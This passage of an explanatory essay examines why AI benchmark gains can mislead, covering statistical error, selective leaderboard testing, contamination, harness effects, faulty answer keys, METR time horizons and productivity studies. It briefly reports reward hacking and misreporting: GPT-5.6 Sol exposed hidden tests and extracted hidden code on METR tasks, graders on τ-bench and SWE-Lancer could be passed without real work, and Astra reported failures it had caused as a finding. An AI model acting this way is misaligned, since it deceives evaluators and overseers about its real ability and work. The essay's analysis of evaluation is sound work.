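Some of the list is also out of date. One of its examples of an unjustified prediction is a *New York Times* statement from 2021 that chatbots "will eventually become truly conversational". The article may not have given enough evidence for the prediction, but it came true quite quickly. Another pitfall is describing AI as acting without human supervision. A phrase that overstated what grading software could do in 2019 may accurately describe a newer system. In May 2026 the Associated Press (AP) added an entry for "AI agent" to its Stylebook, a widely used manual for journalists. According to Roush (2026), in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence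 entry*, it covers systems designed to act autonomously on someone's behalf.

### Why reporters rarely go back

In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, says that companies release new products so often that newsrooms can't examine any of them closely. News organisations also reward novelty, and even a day's delay can hurt a story. She most misses follow-up reporting on whether a product worked and whether people used it. Reporters have often moved on to the next release before anyone can answer those questions.

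Felix Simon, who studies news and AI at Oxford, says journalists tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny. He also thinks they concentrate on big model releases and underestimate the effects AI already has. If he is right, these habits could lead the press to exaggerate launches and miss slower changes.

Charlie Warzel of *The Atlantic* points to social media, where reporters see everyone in their feeds discussing the same announcement and swarm around it. He doesn't put all the blame on journalists, though. When prominent people in AI say their products will put most people out of work, reporters have to ask them about it.

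These are the impressions of three experienced observers, without a count of how many stories get a follow-up. But they fit how benchmark news works, since a new score is available immediately and easy to compare with the last one.

Benchmark scores also suit stories about who is winning, because the results table in a release post is practically a ranking. Reynolds Journalism Institute's *Jockeying for attention* (2024) compares such AI coverage with "horse race" reporting on elections, which tends to exaggerate the leader's strengths and everyone else's weaknesses. As in an election poll, the leader may be ahead by less than the margin of error.

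### Are release posts just advertising?

Some critics say that reporters should read release posts as advertisements. A new model can cost billions of dollars to develop, and its maker wants customers and investors, which gives the company a strong reason to show the model at its best. The findings on the choice and labelling of tests support this view.

Companies also publish results that make their products look worse. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos turned flaws in a test version of the Firefox browser into working attacks 72% of the time, but also that nearly all of the successes depended on two flaws and that the rate fell to 4.4% without them. Its documentation for Claude Opus 4.7 included a test on which the model did worse than its predecessor, though Anthropic argued that the test didn't reflect how people use the model.

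Advertising alone doesn't easily explain such disclosures. But they may be buried in technical documents of more than 200 pages, which few reporters will read on launch day. Anyone who repeats the 72% without the 4.4% overstates the result, even though the company published both.

Outsiders can also rerun many of the tests. Epoch AI compared published scores on GPQA Diamond with its own results for one leading model from each of eight developers. No published score differed significantly from Epoch's, and the largest gap was 2.8 points. However, because of Epoch's margins of error, the comparison would have missed inflation smaller than about four to six points.

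A newer project matched many more pairs of company and third-party scores. Its methodology page, *How We Built This*, reports that company scores were about 0.2 percentage points higher on average as of March 2026. But only 15 benchmarks had enough data, and the method can't detect whether a model saw the test questions in training, since that would raise both scores.

Rerunning a benchmark sometimes reveals differences that matter. OpenAI said its o3 model had answered over 25% of the questions in FrontierMath, but the score probably came from a version with more computing power than the one it later released, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. An OpenAI executive mentioned the aggressive computing settings when he announced the score, but headlines can easily omit that kind of qualification. The testers may not be fully independent either. The Decoder's *AI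 benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* notes that OpenAI secretly funded the development of FrontierMath, which Epoch AI runs.

On the whole, "advertising" is a fair description of how companies choose and label results, but the numbers are still worth taking seriously. Chan, whose essay is highly critical of release posts, says that specific claims about benchmark performance are almost always correct. The problem is usually the comparison next to the number or the broader ability it supposedly shows.

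*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that companies give new models to outside testers at least a week before launch, and that the testers publish their results on launch day. This would especially help reporters, who would have an independent score while writing their stories.

### Advice for reporters

The AP added a guide to covering AI to its Stylebook in August 2023. According to Meir's *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, the guide warns journalists about far-fetched claims from developers and advises against quoting companies on the power of their technology without checking what they say. Garance Burke, who led the work, goes further in the Reuters Institute's *Focus on the humans, not the robots* (2023), telling reporters to be wary of developers who call their tools "breakthrough" or "revolutionary" and to consult auditors, academics and regulators who know the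 systems.

In *How to report better on artificial intelligence*, published by the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) in 2023, Kapoor and the journalists Hilke Schellmann and Ari Sen suggest questions to ask when a company claims something like 95% accuracy. One is whether the company tested the model on realistic examples or only on data it had set aside from the original collection. Another is whether accuracy is the right measure. In cancer screening, for instance, a missed tumour and a false alarm have very different consequences.

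Newsrooms can also run their own tests, as CJR's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (2025) recommends. When OpenAI promoted GPT-5's better visual reasoning, researchers at Columbia's Tow Center found it slightly better at working out when, where and by whom a photo was taken. The investigative group Bellingcat found it much worse than an earlier OpenAI model at identifying the place a photo shows. Both tasks involve visual reasoning, so a reporter who ran only one could have overstated or understated the model's progress.

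Much of this advice takes time that reporters on a launch-day deadline don't have, and there is little evidence on whether it has changed AI coverage. Health news gives some reason for hope. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that 28% of press releases on correlational studies overstated cause and effect in 2014, and 13% did in 2015, after Sumner and colleagues' widely publicised paper. The drop may have had other causes, and although exaggeration in news stories also fell, it fell by too little to rule out chance.

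## Why can a higher benchmark score mean little?

A journalist can copy a score correctly from an honest release post and still mislead readers, because scores can rise even when the model is no better. Luck, selective publication of results, leaked questions and a favourable test set-up can all raise them. Other faults, such as wrong answer keys, usually lower scores and can hide real progress.

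### Chance

The questions in a benchmark are a sample of all the questions its makers could have written. A model would score a little higher or lower on another sample of the same kind. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) estimates this variation by treating a benchmark's questions as random draws from an endless pool of similar ones. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the chance variation) is √(p(1−p)/n).

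In 2024 Anthropic reported that Claude 3 Opus scored 86.8% on MMLU, against 86.4% for GPT-4. MMLU has 14,079 questions, so the standard error of Opus's score is √(0.868 × 0.132 / 14,079), or about 0.29 percentage points. GPT-4's is almost the same. Squaring the two errors, adding them and taking the square root gives the standard error of the gap, about 0.41 points. The gap of 0.4 points is therefore about one standard error, and researchers usually want about two before they rule out chance. Two equally good models would differ by this much or more about a third of the time.

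This calculation treats the two runs as independent, but both models answered the same questions. A question that both got right, or both got wrong, doesn't help show which model is better, so a paired comparison uses only the questions on which they disagreed. Opus's lead amounts to about 56 questions. If the models' successes were unrelated, they would disagree on roughly 3,270 questions, and a lead of 56 would again be about one standard error. If they disagreed on only 500, Opus would have answered 278 of those correctly and GPT-4 222, a lead of 2.5 standard errors, which is unlikely to be luck. The two published percentages don't show which case is closer to the truth.

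Some gaps are too large to be due to chance, even on a small test. HumanEval, a set of programming problems, has only 164 questions, so each score has a standard error of three or four points. According to Chan, Opus scored 84.9% on it and GPT-4 scored 67%. That gap is nearly four times the standard error of the difference, even without comparing the models' answers question by question.

The formula underestimates the standard error when questions come in groups. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may miss several questions at once. When Miller adjusted for this in real results from Anthropic's models, the standard error tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34.

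*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### The best of many tries

Chance distorts scores more when a company can see several results and publish only the best one. Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of language models, gives visitors two anonymous answers to their question and asks which is better. It turns the votes into ratings that account for each opponent's strength, much as chess ratings do. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million of these contests and found that the site had let a few companies test unreleased versions of their models privately and publish only the rating they chose. By their count, Meta privately tested 27 versions between January and March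 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10.

Suppose a company submits 27 copies of the same model, and luck typically moves each rating by about 11 points, roughly what Arena's margins of error imply for a new model. On average, the highest of the 27 ratings will be about 22 points above the model's true level, even though the copies are identical.

In a small test on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model received 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The paper also simulates the gain from testing many versions. The size of that gain is much less certain than its direction, because the paper gives inconsistent figures, about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points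 from 20 in another.

When the versions differ, picking the highest-rated one will often pick a better model, so some of the gain is real, and developers have to choose between candidates somehow. But luck also raises the published rating, and a rival that submitted only one model gets no such boost. The site also didn't guarantee that the public could use the version that earned the rating.

The researchers disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. They want Arena to publish every rating and to limit each company to perhaps three private test versions at a time.

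A record benchmark score is the highest of many attempts, so it is more likely than an ordinary result to be partly due to good luck, and it will tend to fall a little if someone repeats the test. Companies benefit from similar selection when they choose which benchmarks to show in a release post.

### Questions the model has already seen

Developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text, and most popular benchmarks are public. If a benchmark's questions or answers end up in the training data, researchers call the benchmark contaminated. A model that can solve 60% of the questions but has memorised the answers to a random tenth of them will score 64%. A bigger test won't correct this, because memorising a tenth of the answers adds four percentage points whether the test has 100 questions or 10,000.

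Bean and colleagues think contamination has probably contributed to rising scores on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. When other researchers wrote similar new questions, models did significantly worse on them. A drop like this doesn't prove contamination, because the new questions may be harder. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. They attributed the drops to slightly harder images rather than to models fitted too closely to the old ones.

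Developers can also train for a test without seeing its questions. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of prompts drawn from Chatbot Arena. When they raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70%, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the extra data brought little benefit on other tasks. The models had learned what Arena's visitors ask and which answers they prefer, so the higher win rate was not a sign of general ability.

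A field can adapt to a popular benchmark over the years without anyone intending to cheat, because researchers keep the methods that raise scores on it and drop the rest. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers keep some questions secret and add a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps people detect whether the benchmark has ended up in a model's training data.

### One model, two set-ups

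A harness is the software, prompts and tools that testers put around a model. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles in which models aren't told the rules or the goal, shows how much the harness can affect scores. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tests models with a standard harness that lets them carry forward notes of their choice. It has also tested OpenAI's models with an adapter made for them.

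| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports a score of 62.7%, which cost $26,000 to obtain. OpenAI's announcement highlighted a score of 99.9%, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newer model needed a special set-up to get a perfect score. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's standard figure of 70.3% in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

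The harness couldn't have solved the puzzles without the model, and Astra got well over half of the available marks in the standard set-up, so the headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. But the 37-point gap is much larger than the gains of a few points that many claims of a new record are based on.

Which score to report depends on the question. Comparing two companies' models requires testing both in the same harness. The adapted score is the one to use for judging what AI can do after its maker has prepared the set-up. Ordinary customers will get that higher performance only if the product includes an equivalent set-up.

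### Wrong answer keys

In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used one of its agents and a team of human experts to audit the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions among the 2,500 in Humanity's Last Exam. It estimated that 29% of the official answers to these questions, give or take 3.7 points, conflicted directly with published research. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), the literature supported about half of the answers, and about 20% depended on interpretation.

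The errors probably arose largely because the makers wanted questions that the leading models of the time would fail. Choosing questions this way makes sense for a hard test, but it also favours faulty ones. If the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, and the question looks hard. Reviewers might have caught more of these, but they spent only a few minutes on each question, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

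The exam's creators, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), later added their own check of a health-focused subset to their paper, *Humanity's Last Exam*. They found a lower rate of disputed answers, 18%, or 25% under conditions closer to FutureHouse's. Either figure is high for an answer key, though the audit covered chemistry and biology and doesn't measure the rate in mathematics or history.

If all 29% are wrong, a model that knew every correct answer would score about 71% on those questions. Models that know 80% and 90% of the answers would score about 57% and 64%, shrinking the gap between them from ten points to seven. A journalist who took 64% as the limit of what the better model knows would understate its ability.

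Faulty grading can also raise a model's score. Benchmarks for AI agents often use a program to decide whether the agent has finished a task, and some of these programs are easy to satisfy. One customer-service benchmark, τ-bench, counted some empty responses as successes. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, left the answers where agents could access them, so an agent could score 100% without doing the work.

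### Near the top of the scale

A new record on a saturated benchmark may come from only a few more correct answers. MNIST, for example, asks models to identify handwritten digits. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) puts current accuracy at about 99.87% and notes that researchers regard the test as essentially solved. That accuracy means 13 mistakes on the standard set of 10,000 test images. A method that made 10 mistakes would raise accuracy by 0.03 percentage points, or cut errors by 23%. Both descriptions would be correct, but a difference of three mistakes could easily be due to chance.

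The choice between accuracy and error rate also matters on tests that still have room for improvement. Rises from 50% to 55% and from 90% to 95% are both gains of five points, but the first removes a tenth of the errors and the second removes half. GPT-6.2 Astra's gain of 0.1 points on its predecessor in the adapted harness removed the entire shortfall, while its gain of 7.6 points in the standard harness removed only a fifth.

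The better measure depends on how the model is used. The error rate is more useful for long tasks and for people who have to find and correct every mistake. If a job has ten steps that must all succeed, and failures are independent, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the job 35% of the time. At 95% per step, it will finish 60% of the time. Dismissing the last few points on a benchmark can therefore understate progress, as long as the remaining errors are the model's and not mistakes in the answer key.

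Many well-known tests have now reached this stage. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls one kind of reasoning test obsolete: text-only tasks that are easy to grade and take human experts at most several hours. Its typical example is the science test GPQA. Its suggested replacements include tasks with pictures, much longer tasks, problems no human has solved, and work that needs a human judge. In one informal test, Epoch's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models at which step of the manual each part was first used. The top models scored around 40%.

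Tests like these take more time and money to make, and their makers have less guidance. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, argues that developers know how to raise scores, though doing so is expensive, but that nobody has an equally clear method for writing meaningful tests at the frontier.

### Measuring something else

Even a clean test with correct answers and plenty of room for higher scores may not measure the ability it is named for. This is a problem of construct validity, the main subject of the review by Bean and colleagues. Their team of 29 experts examined benchmarks from six leading conferences up to 2024. They found that 78.2% of papers defined the ability they meant to test, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, because the ability had many possible definitions or no clear one. Only 53.4% of papers offered evidence that the test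 measured the intended ability. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a plain-language request.

In 27.0% of the benchmarks, the makers relied at least partly on easily available questions. The review's example is AIME, an American school mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score is poor evidence of how a model would handle larger numbers.

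The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and a test can be good even if its paper fails to defend it. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but they are less comfortable with treating its scores as a measure of logical reasoning.

We can also check a benchmark's label against its results. If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities, two reasoning tests should rank models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that rankings on reasoning tests agreed with rankings on knowledge tests about as much as with each other.

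A test's format sometimes affected model rankings more than the ability it was meant to measure. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (turning down harmful requests), a shared scoring method predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared ability label. Scores on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, tracked reasoning. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it misread the question.

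Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a single general ability may drive scores on many tests, which they did not adjust for. If so, a story about a breakthrough in reasoning might be wrong to single out reasoning, but the model might also have improved at many other things. It is a more serious mistake to treat a benchmark's name as a finding about the model. The name ARC-AGI-3 contains the abbreviation for artificial general intelligence, and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry's claims, warned against this mistake in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He calls the model's result "great and impressive" but not proof of general intelligence, and he expects the model to have trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. Benchmark scores alone can't settle whether it will.

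### Why benchmarks worked anyway

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts most of these criticisms but argues that benchmarks have still driven real progress. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". The mistake was that researchers put test questions online, although statistical theory says to lock them away. For years, thousands of people adjusted their models to score better on these questions. In theory, this should have produced models that were good at the tests and little else.

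The history of ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying pictures, suggests that higher scores can reflect real progress. In 2012 an eight-layer neural network beat every other method by a wide margin, and Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) credits that result with starting the deep learning revolution. Researchers kept competing on ImageNet for nearly a decade, and the models kept improving at other tasks too.

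Hardt's explanation is that rankings carry over from one test to another even though scores don't. The order of models on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten categories, largely agrees with their order on ImageNet. Researchers also built a deliberately different dataset, ImageNot, from messy web data. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. On the rebuilt test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, every model's accuracy fell by about ten points, but the ranking changed little, and models that had done better on the old tests led by even more on the new ones.

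Benchmarks can also deflate hype. Quanta Magazine describes a 1987 speech recognition test, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which the most advanced AI systems couldn't beat simpler statistical methods. The result contributed to a long period of low interest and funding.

Hardt's case is strong for the ImageNet years, though nobody can know whether progress would have been slower without benchmarks. He is less confident about language models. Nobody outside the companies knows what text a model was trained on, so a weaker model may rank higher because it "crammed better for the test". He proposes giving every model the same extra training on material similar to the test before comparing them. Companies also average many tests into one ranking, and adding a few weak models to some of these rankings can change the order at the top.

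The evidence on language models is mixed. Chatbot Arena shows that selective testing can distort a ranking as well as a score. But Desai and colleagues found agreement between tests of different abilities, which suggests that a model with a large lead on several of them is probably better. This agreement is much weaker evidence that a model is better when it leads by half a point on one test.

Hardt worries most that researchers will run out of ways to grade models with more knowledge than the people who write the tests. Researchers could use other models as graders, but these tend to be biased towards their own answers. Statisticians can correct some of that bias with a small number of human judgements. But when the new model is at least as good as the one grading it, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgements would.

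## What do benchmark gains say about real work?

Even on a well-made test with a correct answer key, scores are usually percentages, which are hard to relate to a job. An employer who reads that a model gained six points on a science exam can't tell which tasks it could now take over. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a group that tests how much AI models can do on their own, tries to solve this by reporting its results in hours of human work. Its graph of these "time horizons" has drawn a lot of attention, and many people have misread it.

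### How METR turns scores into hours

METR's current test, introduced in *Time Horizon 1.1* in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can grade.

For most of the tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the same work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If one engineer needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

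Each model then tries each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped line showing the model's chance of success at each task length. In its simplest form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵏ), where k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the model's time horizon. If h is four hours and k is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

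Two numbers determine the whole curve, so the horizons for other success rates aren't independent measurements. If a new model improves only on the longest tasks, the curve gets flatter. The estimated length of task that the model can complete 80% of the time can then fall, even though the model does no worse on short tasks.

The table shows some of METR's January 2026 estimates. METR corrected a mistake in the curve-fitting in March that affected its measurements.

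| Model | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 min | 1.6 min to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

### What the hours don't mean

A headline like "AI can now work for five hours without help" would be a misreading of the last row of the table, because the hours are how long a person needs for the task. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

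A 50% success rate is an average across tasks of a given length, and a model's chance of success on any one of them can be much higher or lower. When GPT-5's estimated horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share the work.

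The people METR hires are experienced but new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need much less time, so a five-hour horizon covers less than five hours of an established employee's work.

The horizon also applies mainly to software. In a follow-up, METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons themselves differed greatly in length. In an essay for METR, one of the main researchers on the original study puts the horizon for mathematics close to that for software, but the horizon for visual computer use, where a model works from what is on the screen, at 40 to 100 times shorter. A model with a five-hour software horizon would therefore have a horizon of between three and seven and a half minutes for visual computer use. The researcher puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's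 horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

### How reliable is the graph?

METR first put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculates these intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples from its tasks and results and refitting the curve to each one. The essay says it is unclear whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that there is little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one. News stories about a new record are often based on differences of that size.

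The interval was so wide because the test had few tasks that Opus 4.5 couldn't do. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which raised the estimate for Opus 4.5 by 11% and narrowed the interval considerably. But people had completed and timed only five of the 31. If METR overestimated how long the other 26 take, it also overestimated the horizons of the strongest models.

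The enlarged test was soon too limited to measure stronger models reliably. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR doesn't test every notable model, so the graph isn't a complete record of the best ones.

Cheating by models has made measurement harder still. In June 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, the model put code in its interim submissions that exposed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depends heavily on whether METR counts such runs as successes or failures. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication.

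METR's time-horizon curve assumes that tasks get harder for AI by the same amount each time the human working time doubles. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) challenges this assumption by refitting the data for 228 tasks and 26 models without it. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

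The table's seventeenfold rise in horizon, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, probably makes the improvement look bigger than it was, because much of the rise falls in the range where longer tasks weren't much harder. The later rise from one hour to more than five lies entirely outside that range, so Fithian's finding gives no reason to discount it.

There are also doubts about whether tasks that take people longer are harder for models. On SWE-Lancer, the benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price didn't predict whether a model could do it, although price should roughly reflect the hours an engineer needs. The essay's author doesn't know why.

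The essay defends the slope of the trend rather than any single point on it. Task lengths range from seconds to many hours, roughly a factor of 10,000, so a twofold error in one estimate hardly affects the overall growth rate. The original study found that the horizon doubled every six to seven months and projected that it would reach a month of human work (167 hours) in 2030.

That defence seems right for the long run, but the recent rate is less certain. The doubling time for models released since 2023 was 165 days with the old tasks and 131 with the new ones. For models released since 2024, it was 109 days with the old tasks and 89 with the new. METR attributes the change to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks. Growth has been faster than the original trend on either set, but "doubling every 89 days" isn't a law. In a November 2026 report for METR, *AI R&D-relevant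 model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues described abilities relevant to AI research as improving quickly and getting harder to measure.

### Programmers at work

METR's tasks cover software better than any other field, so if longer horizons lead to more output anywhere, we should see it in software. But trials of AI coding tools have had conflicting results. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites randomised trials in which developers finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI. In a more recent trial, in 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to do 246 real tasks and chose at random which ones they would do with AI tools. Dubach, in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*, reports that the developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster.

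The random design makes this good evidence about those developers and the tools of the time, but the group was small (16 people) and the tools have changed a great deal since. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) links to an update on this work and to an exploratory attempt to estimate time savings from records of coding agents' sessions. The gap between how fast the developers felt and how fast they were is a reason to distrust stories based on users' own estimates.

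A newer, much larger study followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company's technology chief, who worked on the study, told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. He wanted twice as many merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before adding them to the product. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the share that the company later reverted stayed flat.

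The company reached its target in the tenth month, but AI seems to account for only part of the rise. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same month. Their main estimate was a 46% gain. Two stricter methods gave gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, but the researchers think those methods understate an effect that grows with use. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, though this may be because productive people use AI more.

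The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that engineers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The researchers still don't claim that the company became twice as productive, because the number of pull requests doesn't measure what the code achieves. They regard the results as an upper limit for the industry, since this company was keen on AI and didn't limit what its developers could spend on it.

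Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examine later stages of the work in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table shows how much output rose after developers had adopted three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

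| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

A journalist could accurately report from this table either that AI multiplies programmers' output by 17 or that AI raises their output by 30%. The 30% is closer to what customers would notice. The study is observational, so it can't fully rule out that people adopt AI just as they are about to become busier. However, before they adopted AI, the adopters' activity wasn't rising faster than that of the people matched with them.

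### Complete assignments

Other researchers give models whole assignments and ask whether an employer or client would accept the result. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark comes close to this. Its realistic tasks come from many occupations, and hundreds of experts helped write them. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on the benchmark shortly after its release, but AI's effect on the economy remained muted.

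In October 2026, Epoch's staff tested whether AI could do their own jobs. They gave six leading models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model received its own Google account and about the same background information as a new employee, and had one attempt at each task without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

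*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Epoch would have rejected every task or sent it back for changes. The models did better on coding and data analysis than on work that takes judgement. In a pilot experiment, for example, Astra set the text limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

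Newer models also fall short of the standard for employees. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores, and none met it. This is strong evidence against the claim in headlines that AI can already replace office workers in general, but it comes from one small research organisation that judges AI by its own standards.

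The Remote Labor Index covers more kinds of work, using real freelance projects in fields including architecture, animation, audio and web apps. Human judges decide whether the AI's result is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of the projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark came out. The newer models also had a better harness, so some of the improvement may come from the software around them.

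### Why the gains shrink

Test gains shrink in practice partly because people have to check an unreliable model's work and redo its failures. Suppose a task takes four hours by hand, and a model gets it right half the time and otherwise produces nothing useful. Instructing the model takes 10 minutes and checking its work takes 30. On average, the person spends 40 minutes on the model and two hours redoing failures, which saves a third of the time. If checking takes two hours, the average rises to 4 hours 10 minutes, which is longer than doing the task by hand.

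The essay for METR says that some tasks aren't worth automating below a success rate of 98%, especially when errors have serious consequences and are hard to spot. METR's test can't show which tasks meet that standard. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work AI can take over, because failures on longer tasks may be more complicated and take longer to fix.

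Models also lack context that employees get from old conversations, unwritten rules and years with the same code, whereas a benchmark task supplies everything the model needs. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole than when a program graded it. Similarly, at the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44% in code collections started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to separate from chance. The newer collections also use more modern technology, so age may not be the whole explanation.

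The time people need to check the work is another limit. At the same company, pull requests tripled but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from 19% to 84%. People looked less closely and may have missed faults, so the flat rate of reverted changes is weaker evidence of quality than it first appears.

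Developers elsewhere are also using AI to deal with the extra reviewing. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, but at most 23% let it write review comments on its own. Interviews in the study suggest that the growing number of pull requests may have pushed people towards AI review, though the survey can't prove it.

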